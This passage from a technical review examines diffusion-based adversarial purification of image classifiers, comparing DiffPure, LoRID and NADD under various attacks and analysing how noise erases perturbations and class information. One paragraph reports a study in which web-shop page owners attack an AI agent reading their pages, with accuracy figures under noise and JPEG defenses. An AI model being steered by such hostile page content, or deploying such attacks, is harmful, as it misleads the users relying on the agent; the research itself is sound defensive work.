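Kassis and colleagues defeated even the vote by choosing a different kind of perturbation. Their attack spreads smooth changes over neighboring pixels and limits them with a measure of perceived similarity instead of a cap on each pixel. With 128 votes, DiffPure kept 2.7 to 3.1 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with eight votes it kept none on ImageNet. The intuition behind the wash-out argument is weakest for such changes, because noise hides fine texture far better than coarse shapes. For any fixed set of attacked images, more noise lowers the divergence, but an attacker can respond with a coarser perturbation.

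The result cannot be compared with those for the 8/255 budget, because the smooth changes can exceed it. Adversarial training did not help either. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, the same attack left a robust accuracy of 0.78 percent on CIFAR-10.

### Attackers with less access

A defender can object that these tests give the attacker too much access and time. The attacker knows the weights of both the purifier and the classifier. Each attack step takes about 17 seconds with ten noise draws, so 100 steps take nearly half an hour for one small CIFAR-10 image.

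Results for weaker attackers support the objection. Kang and colleagues tried two attacks that use only the defense's outputs, and DiffPure kept about 83 percent robust accuracy against both, six percentage points below its clean accuracy. In tests by Nie and colleagues, perturbations made against the classifier alone did no measurable harm.

But a defender can't easily rely on keeping the purifier secret, because DiffPure uses a publicly available diffusion model. The time needed to compute the attack also doesn't matter much to someone who can prepare the image in advance.

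*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* goes outside the usual benchmarks and tests attacks by web-shop page owners on an AI agent that reads their pages, both when the owner knows how the agent cleans up its input and when the owner doesn't. With added Gaussian noise, the agent's accuracy was 39.6 percent against an attacker who didn't know about the noise and 12.1 percent against one who did. With JPEG compression, it fell from 40.0 to 8.3 percent. The attack averaged over only two noise draws, so a more careful one might lower accuracy further. Both defenses are simple transformations without a diffusion model, but noise is the part of diffusion purification that the theorem covers.

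An accuracy of 45 percent is still a large improvement for an ordinary classifier, which gets every attacked image wrong without a defense. But purification can harm classifiers that are already robust. Wang, Fu and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 60.0 percent. With the purifier, the average accuracy over runs was between 51.8 and 53.7 percent, depending on the attack, and only about 35 percent of images were classified correctly in all ten runs. If noising and denoising simply removed perturbations, they should not have lowered a robust classifier's accuracy by six points or more.

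None of this affects certificates from randomized smoothing. They bound the worst case over all perturbations within their radius, which Theorem 3.1 does not, and they require no assumptions about the score network. Apart from their small stated chance of error, they also hold under repeated submission, because they concern the majority label.

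## Why the same noise erases what marks the class

A defender could counter a stronger attack with more noise, but by t = 1 the noise would erase the picture along with any perturbation. Nie and colleagues therefore describe t* as a compromise between removing local perturbations and preserving the global structure that determines the label. Their theorem doesn't help find this compromise, because it applies equally to the class and the perturbation.

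### Cats and dogs in the theorem

Theorem 3.1 applies to two classes of images just as it does to clean and attacked images. Let pₜ be the distribution of noised cat images and qₜ that of noised dog images. The same proof shows that the KL divergence between them falls as t increases, as long as they differ, and by t = 1 both distributions are practically the same Gaussian.

This limits accuracy directly. If cats and dogs are equally common, the best possible guess from a noised image is right with probability

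½ + ½ · TV(pₜ, qₜ).

No denoiser can raise this limit, because its only input is the noised image. It can generate whiskers where the noise has hidden them, but the only evidence of whether the animal was a cat or a dog is what remains in that image.

With more than two classes, the mutual information between the label c and the noised image measures how much the image still reveals about its class. It equals

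I(c; x(t)) = Σ π_c · KL(p_{c,t} ‖ pₜ),

where π_c is the share of class c, p_{c,t} is the distribution of its noised images and pₜ is now that of all noised images together. Each term compares two distributions that go through the same noising, so Theorem 3.1 applies to each of them. The information about the label falls until none is left.

Purification at t* therefore works only if noised attacked cats are close to noised clean cats and noised cats are far from noised dogs. The distances between images seem to leave plenty of room for both. If pixel values vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, two unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures are typically about 39 apart, while a perturbation within the usual budget has a length of at most 3.48. At t = 0.5, where σₜ is 3.41, the largest such perturbation moves the image by about one standard deviation of the noise, while an unrelated picture is more than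 11 standard deviations away. A denoiser choosing only between one known cat photograph and one known dog photograph would almost never choose wrongly.

A real denoiser needs much more evidence, because it has to recognize a cat it has never seen, in an unknown pose against an unknown background. In the certification results for one-step denoising, accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images was already down to 48 percent at a noise level of 2 on this scale.

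### A sturdy feature and a fragile one

An example shows how noise can remove a perturbation and keep the class, and when it can't. Each point has two features and belongs to one of two equally common classes, labeled +1 and −1. Feature 1 is the label plus Gaussian scatter with standard deviation 0.3. Feature 2 is 0.1 times the label plus Gaussian scatter with standard deviation 0.02. The attacker leaves feature 1 unchanged but can shift feature 2 by 0.2, which is enough to reverse its sign.

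After noise of standard deviation σ, the noisy features z₁ and z₂ give the following log-odds in favor of class +1:

2z₁ / (0.09 + σ²) + 0.2z₂ / (0.0004 + σ²).

Without noise, the best classifier gives feature 1 a weight of 22.2 and feature 2 a weight of 500. It relies mostly on feature 2 because that feature's scatter is so small. For clean points of class +1, the log-odds average 72.2 with a standard deviation of 12.0, so the classifier almost never makes an error. The attack lowers the average to −27.8, and the classifier is then right only 1.0 percent of the time.

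With noise of 0.5, the weights become 5.9 and 0.8. The log-odds average 5.96 for clean points and 5.80 for attacked ones, so the attack hardly matters any more. If the denoiser resamples from the exact posterior, it returns a point of class +1 with that class's posterior probability, and the classifier labels the new point correctly. Averaging this probability over the noise gives an accuracy of 93.7 percent on clean points and 93.2 percent on attacked ones.

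| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no purification) | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 97.1 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| 0.5 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| 2 | 60.1 | 59.9 |

*Calculated for exact posterior resampling, in percent.*

The attacker reversed feature 2 at every point, yet with noise of 0.5 the purified feature 2 has the right sign 93 percent of the time. The noise erased feature 2, and the denoiser reconstructed it from feature 1. This works only because feature 1 contains the same information and survives the noise. Without feature 1, the same purifier would be right for 52 percent of clean points and 48 percent of attacked ones, and no noise level would do better than chance under attack.

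Between the two classes, the KL divergence drops from 72 nats to 6.0 at σ = 0.5 and to 0.49 at σ = 2. Between clean and attacked points of one class, it drops from 50 nats to 0.08 and 0.005 at the same noise levels. The divergence between classes is then about 75 times the divergence within a class at σ = 0.5 and about 100 times at σ = 2, close to the ratio of the squared distances. More noise can't raise the ratio much further, so it only lowers accuracy.

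### Coarse shapes and fine detail

The intuition that noise removes local structure first can be stated more exactly in terms of spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. In natural photographs, power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the frequency, so broad shapes account for most of the variation. The added noise is white, so it has the same power at every frequency and obscures the finest detail first as it grows.

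If a CIFAR-10 image follows an exact inverse-square law, one color channel with a standard deviation of 0.5 has power of about 12.4/k² in a pattern of k cycles. The noise has power σₜ² in every pattern. The two are equal at about 10 cycles when t = 0.1, 3 cycles when t = 0.3 and a single cycle when t = 0.5. The finest stripes that fit across 32 pixels have 16 cycles, so at DiffPure's setting the noise dominates only the finest detail and the broad shapes remain visible.

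White noise hides a checkerboard no better than a uniform brightening of the same length, so it need not remove a perturbation just because the perturbation is fine. If anything, the checkerboard stands out more, because natural images vary so little at that frequency. With Gaussian images of this kind, a perturbation at 16 cycles leaves nine times as much KL divergence at t = 0.1 as one of equal length at 3 cycles.

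Substituting the power at each frequency for the variance v in the earlier contraction formula, v/(v + σₜ²), we find that the denoiser leaves 29 percent of the perturbation at 16 cycles and 92 percent of the one at 3 cycles. The frequency argument therefore depends on denoising, and purification protects the image only if the perturbation is mostly fine-grained.

A cap of 8/255 per pixel value allows a smooth brightening as well as a checkerboard, so adversarial perturbations don't have to be high-frequency. DiffPure resisted attacks on the classifier alone but not smooth perturbations. This is consistent with noise removing fine patterns more easily than coarse ones, though the smooth perturbations had a different budget. These tests didn't measure the frequencies of ordinary perturbations, but an attacker who knows about the denoiser has good reason to use lower frequencies.

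An image's class depends on fine detail as well as coarse shape. Some classes differ in little besides fur, feathers or the pattern of a coat. A filter that kept only the coarse part of the image would remove this detail along with the perturbation.

### The noise level at which the class changes

In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) examined what survives when a diffusion model noises and then denoises a picture. They noised ImageNet photographs to various diffusion times and denoised them with a model that receives no class label. For 10,000 photographs, they compared how a classifier network represented the original and the result, layer by layer. Early layers respond to local features such as edges, and the final layer gives the class scores.

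In the early layers, the similarity declined gradually as the noise increased. In the final layer, it dropped sharply about halfway through the noising process. The result usually belonged to the original class before that point, but its class was close to random afterward.

Beyond the drop, the early layers were the most similar. Local features of the original appeared in new objects. A leopard became a butterfly with the leopard's colors and black spots, and a sofa's armrests took the shape of a car's headlights. Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree with an earlier study, which had concluded from individual pictures that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. Their result doesn't concern perturbations, but it shows that noise strong enough to erase the class can leave small structures behind.

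They explain the sudden change with a model in which a class label produces a few high-level features, each of these produces smaller ones, and so on down to the visible pieces of the image. In one version, every feature takes one of 32 values and produces two features below it. Each value can produce eight equally valid pairs, so only a quarter of all possible pairs ever occur. Any other pair must contain an error, which neighboring features help to correct.

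Let p be the average probability that the denoiser assigns to the correct value at one level. In their approximation, the probability one level up is then

p′ ≈ (0.993p² + 0.007) / (0.75p² + 0.25).

If p is 0.35 for the visible pieces, repeating this step through ten levels gives the correct class a probability of 97 percent. If p is 0.25, the result is 3 percent, which is chance level for 32 classes. The boundary between these outcomes is at 0.29. A small increase in noise that hardly affects any single piece can therefore erase the class.

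The hierarchy plays the same role as feature 1 in the small example, but on a larger scale. Below the threshold, the class is recorded redundantly across the picture, so the denoiser can use the intact parts to repair the damaged ones. This is the best theoretical argument that purification can preserve the class. But the theory assumes random noise and an optimal denoiser, while an attacker can concentrate the damage where the rest of the picture is least able to correct it.

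A simpler theory treats the classes as Gaussian clouds. Sclocchi and colleagues cite work by Biroli and Mézard, among others, that found denoising settles on one of the clouds around a particular cross-over time. For two equal clouds, the probability of returning to the original cloud under the resampling formula depends only on half the distance between the centers, divided by the combined standard deviation of the cloud and the noise. It is 97 percent if this ratio is 2, 78 percent if it is 1, and 60 percent if it is 0.5. The class is therefore decided when the noise is about as large as half the distance between the classes. According to Sclocchi and colleagues, however, models of this kind can't reproduce the survival of local features in an image whose class has changed.

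Later experiments support the idea of a threshold. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) predicted that the changes would come in connected chunks that would be largest at the threshold, and confirmed this for both images and text. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) measured such correlations using 344 starting images with 128 runs each, and placed the class change somewhat later, at 60 to 70 percent of the noising process.

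DiffPure operates far below this threshold. On the common linear schedule, the halfway point has an effective noise of 3.4, compared with 0.52 at DiffPure's ImageNet setting of t* = 0.15. Its clean accuracy still starts to fall well before the threshold. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog, and noise probably erases the details that distinguish the breeds well before it erases the evidence that the picture shows a dog.

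### Accuracy at different purification times

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues found that clean accuracy falls steadily as t* grows, for example from 91.0 percent at t* = 0.075 to 89.0 percent at t* = 0.1. Robust accuracy rose and then fell, as in the two-feature example. The best t* lay between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack, and was largest for attacks that shift pixels spatially.

Their text gives 0.075 as the best value for per-pixel attacks and 0.1 for Euclidean ones, but their main tests use the reverse. They probably swapped the values in the text, since they also say the Euclidean perturbation needs the least noise.

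A classifier that detects eyeglasses tolerates far more noise. Nie and colleagues tested one on purified portraits from CelebA-HQ. Its clean accuracy was 93.9 percent at t* = 0.4 and 93.8 percent at t* = 0.5, where the noise is ten times as strong as in the main CIFAR-10 test. Glasses cover many pixels in a large portrait, and the classifier has only two possible answers. Robust accuracy rose from 89.5 to 90.6 percent between the same two settings, with an attack budget of 16/255. However, the attack used a shortcut in place of the purifier's real gradients, so the clean figures are more reliable.

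Kang and colleagues varied the purification time on ImageNet under their own attack, which is stronger than the original one. The classifier was a ResNet-50 and the budget 4/255:

| Purification time t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71.9 | 12.5 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 68.8 | 24.6 | 36 |
| 0.15 | 67.8 | 28.1 | 41 |
| 0.20 | 65.6 | 26.8 | 41 |

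*All figures are percentages.*

Raising the purification time from 0.05 to 0.15 more than doubles robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by four points. From 0.15 to 0.2, both decline. Robust accuracy drops by only 1.3 points, which is within sampling error for about 500 images, but it has clearly stopped rising. Kang and colleagues describe the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where a moderate purification time was also the most robust.

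Kang and colleagues suggest that the rise at short times occurs because a shorter denoising process makes it easier for the attacker to compute useful gradients. If they are right, part of the rise reflects the attack getting harder as denoising gets longer, rather than the perturbation washing out, and better gradients would flatten the curve. They attribute the decline at long times to the loss of clean accuracy, which a better attack cannot change.

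### Repeated small doses

The trade-off so far assumes that the defense adds all its noise at once. *LoRID* splits the noise into small doses and denoises the image after each one, typically for 10 to 40 rounds. The reasoning is that a small dose damages the image only slightly and is easy to remove.

In the two-feature example, twenty-five doses of 0.1 add the same total variance as one dose of 0.5. With exact resampling, a clean point changes class in 0.07 percent of rounds, so at least 98.2 percent of points have the right class at the end, compared with 93.7 percent after the single dose. Accuracy under attack is also about 98 percent, because each small dose is large enough to erase feature 2 but rarely carries a point across the gap in feature 1.

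The contraction formula gives a similar result for Gaussian images. One CIFAR-10 setting of *LoRID* uses 24 rounds of 20 steps each, out of a full process of 1,000 steps. On the usual schedule, each round has an effective noise of about 0.077, and the 24 rounds together have the same variance as a single dose of 0.38. In a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.1, the single dose would leave 6 percent of a perturbation, and the 24 small doses would leave about a thousandth of a percent. Where the standard deviation is 2, both would leave about 96 percent. Repeated doses therefore remove much more of whatever is unusual in natural images, but almost nothing extra in directions where those images vary widely.

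The paper's own argument for looping is less convincing. The paper compares L rounds of t/L steps with a single round of t steps by adding up an error term for each round. For a Gaussian signal with variance 1, the sum is 0.14 for 24 rounds of 20 steps and 0.90 for one round of 480 steps. But later steps in a round add more noise than earlier ones, so the single round adds far more noise in total. One round of 111 steps would add as much noise as the 24 short ones, and its error term would be 0.13, so the error term gives no reason to prefer repeated rounds when the total noise is equal.

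The reported results depend strongly on what the attacker knows. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier, *LoRID* reached 88.4 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffPure does equally well against such attacks. When the attacker knew everything and computed exact gradients, averaged over 20 noise draws, 24 rounds gave 84.2 percent clean accuracy and 59.1 percent robust accuracy (54.1 percent in the paper's summary table) with WideResNet-28-10. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, 20 rounds of 25 steps gave 84.6 percent clean accuracy and 66.4 percent robust accuracy.

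*LoRID* presents these figures as large gains over DiffPure's 46.9 and 45.3 percent, but DiffPure's figures come from the attack by Kang and colleagues. LoRID was tested with AutoAttack, which is a weaker test for random purifiers. With the same two classifiers, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63 and 66 percent when the gradients came from a shortened process. The gain on CIFAR-10 is therefore unproven, and LoRID's clean accuracy is about five points lower.

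On ImageNet, 30 rounds of five steps gave 74.0 percent clean accuracy and 56.5 percent robust accuracy. This looks much better than DiffPure's result, but the attack used approximate gradients that skip denoising steps. An attack with exact gradients could lower the robust accuracy, as it did for DiffPure on the same data set.

Some of the trade-off remains. *LoRID* reports in its appendix that the settings with the best clean accuracy are less robust, and that more or longer rounds increase robustness but lower clean accuracy. Enough rounds must erase the class, because each is another random process subject to the data-processing inequality.

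For large perturbations, *LoRID* also compresses the image before first adding noise. It cuts the image into overlapping patches and uses Tucker decomposition to keep only the main patterns in which natural patches vary. This raised robust accuracy from 69.9 to 78.0 percent at a perturbation budget of 32/255, but made no real difference at the usual 8/255. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the purifier, so the tests don't show what would happen if the perturbation lay within the patterns that the compression keeps.

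### More noise with steered denoising

NADD, the defense by Nguyen and colleagues, works best on CIFAR-10 with an effective noise of 16, nearly 50 times DiffPure's 0.34. That much noise removes almost all information about an image's class, so ordinary denoising would return an arbitrary picture. NADD therefore steers the denoising back toward the input.

At each denoising step i, the process averages the denoiser's proposal with a target image:

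new image = (1 − wᵢ) · denoiser's proposal + wᵢ · target.

The target is the incoming image plus a small random offset. The weight wᵢ decreases as the noise level falls, and the steering stops before the end. Nguyen and colleagues choose the offset's length between a lower and an upper limit to keep the output close enough to the input to preserve its class, but not so close that it reproduces the perturbation.

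But the incoming image may be the attacked one, so the steering can restore the perturbation along with the class. The random offset does little to prevent this. It worked best at a maximum length between 0.4 and 1.0, while a full perturbation has a length of 1.74 even on the smaller of the two pixel scales. In thousands of dimensions, a random offset is also nearly at right angles to the perturbation, so the target still contains almost all of the perturbation.

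As in MimicDiffusion, the attacked image re-enters after the noising, so a small divergence at the highest noise level guarantees nothing about the output.

In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, robust accuracy was close to zero when the steering continued to the end, because the denoiser rebuilt the perturbation. Stopping the steering earlier raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. They chose to stop at a noise level of 0.585 for per-pixel attacks and 0.434 for Euclidean ones. On the usual schedule, 0.585 corresponds to t = 0.17, not far above DiffPure's best purification times.

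This suggests that much of the robustness comes from the last, unsteered part of the process. In the two-feature example, complete steering returns the attacked point, and adding unsteered noise of 0.1 at the end then gives 99.6 percent accuracy, however much noise came before. But real steering is only partial, and the earlier noise did matter. With the stopping point fixed, robust accuracy rose as the initial noise grew from 0.5 to 16, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

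Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the extra noise misleads attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. This explanation is closer to secret randomness than to noise washing out the perturbation. Evaluating with fixed noise would help distinguish the two.

Their theorem doesn't settle this, because it guarantees only that the image is within a chosen distance of the input, with high probability, when the steering stops. For an attacked input, this means staying close to the attacked image. The theorem also requires very large weights. With 38 steps, an initial noise of 16, a maximum distance of 1 and a failure probability of 5 percent, every weight must be at least 0.99, so the process would practically jump to the target.

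The measured results are better than those of earlier purifiers:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Plain gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1 | 63.1 | 46.8 |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 90.2 | 70.5 | 55.8 |
| NADD | 90.2 | 71.1 | 59.5 |

*Results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10 and a per-pixel budget of 8/255, in percent, as Nguyen and colleagues report them.*

The plain attack on NADD took 200 steps. NADD needs so few denoising steps that the attacker can compute full gradients, whereas the attacks on the other two defenses used a shortened process. NADD's gain of nearly 13 points over DiffPure is therefore substantial, and it comes with no loss of clean accuracy. Lee and Kim's eight-round defense, proposed alongside their evaluation method, is a form of repeated dosing. Its result also suggests that better denoising can relax the trade-off, although *LoRID*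 objects that the attacker in that test didn't know the dose schedule.

On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, NADD reached 76.2 percent clean accuracy and 44.2 percent robust accuracy, compared with 71.5 and 38.7 percent for DiffPure. These robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, so both are probably too high. NADD takes 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for the eight rounds.

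The steering may not account for the whole gain. NADD uses a newer kind of diffusion model than DiffPure, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, without any steering, a newer design scored about 15 points higher than an older one. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to their method for future work. Such an attack could search for perturbations that the steering restores and the last, unsteered steps fail to remove.
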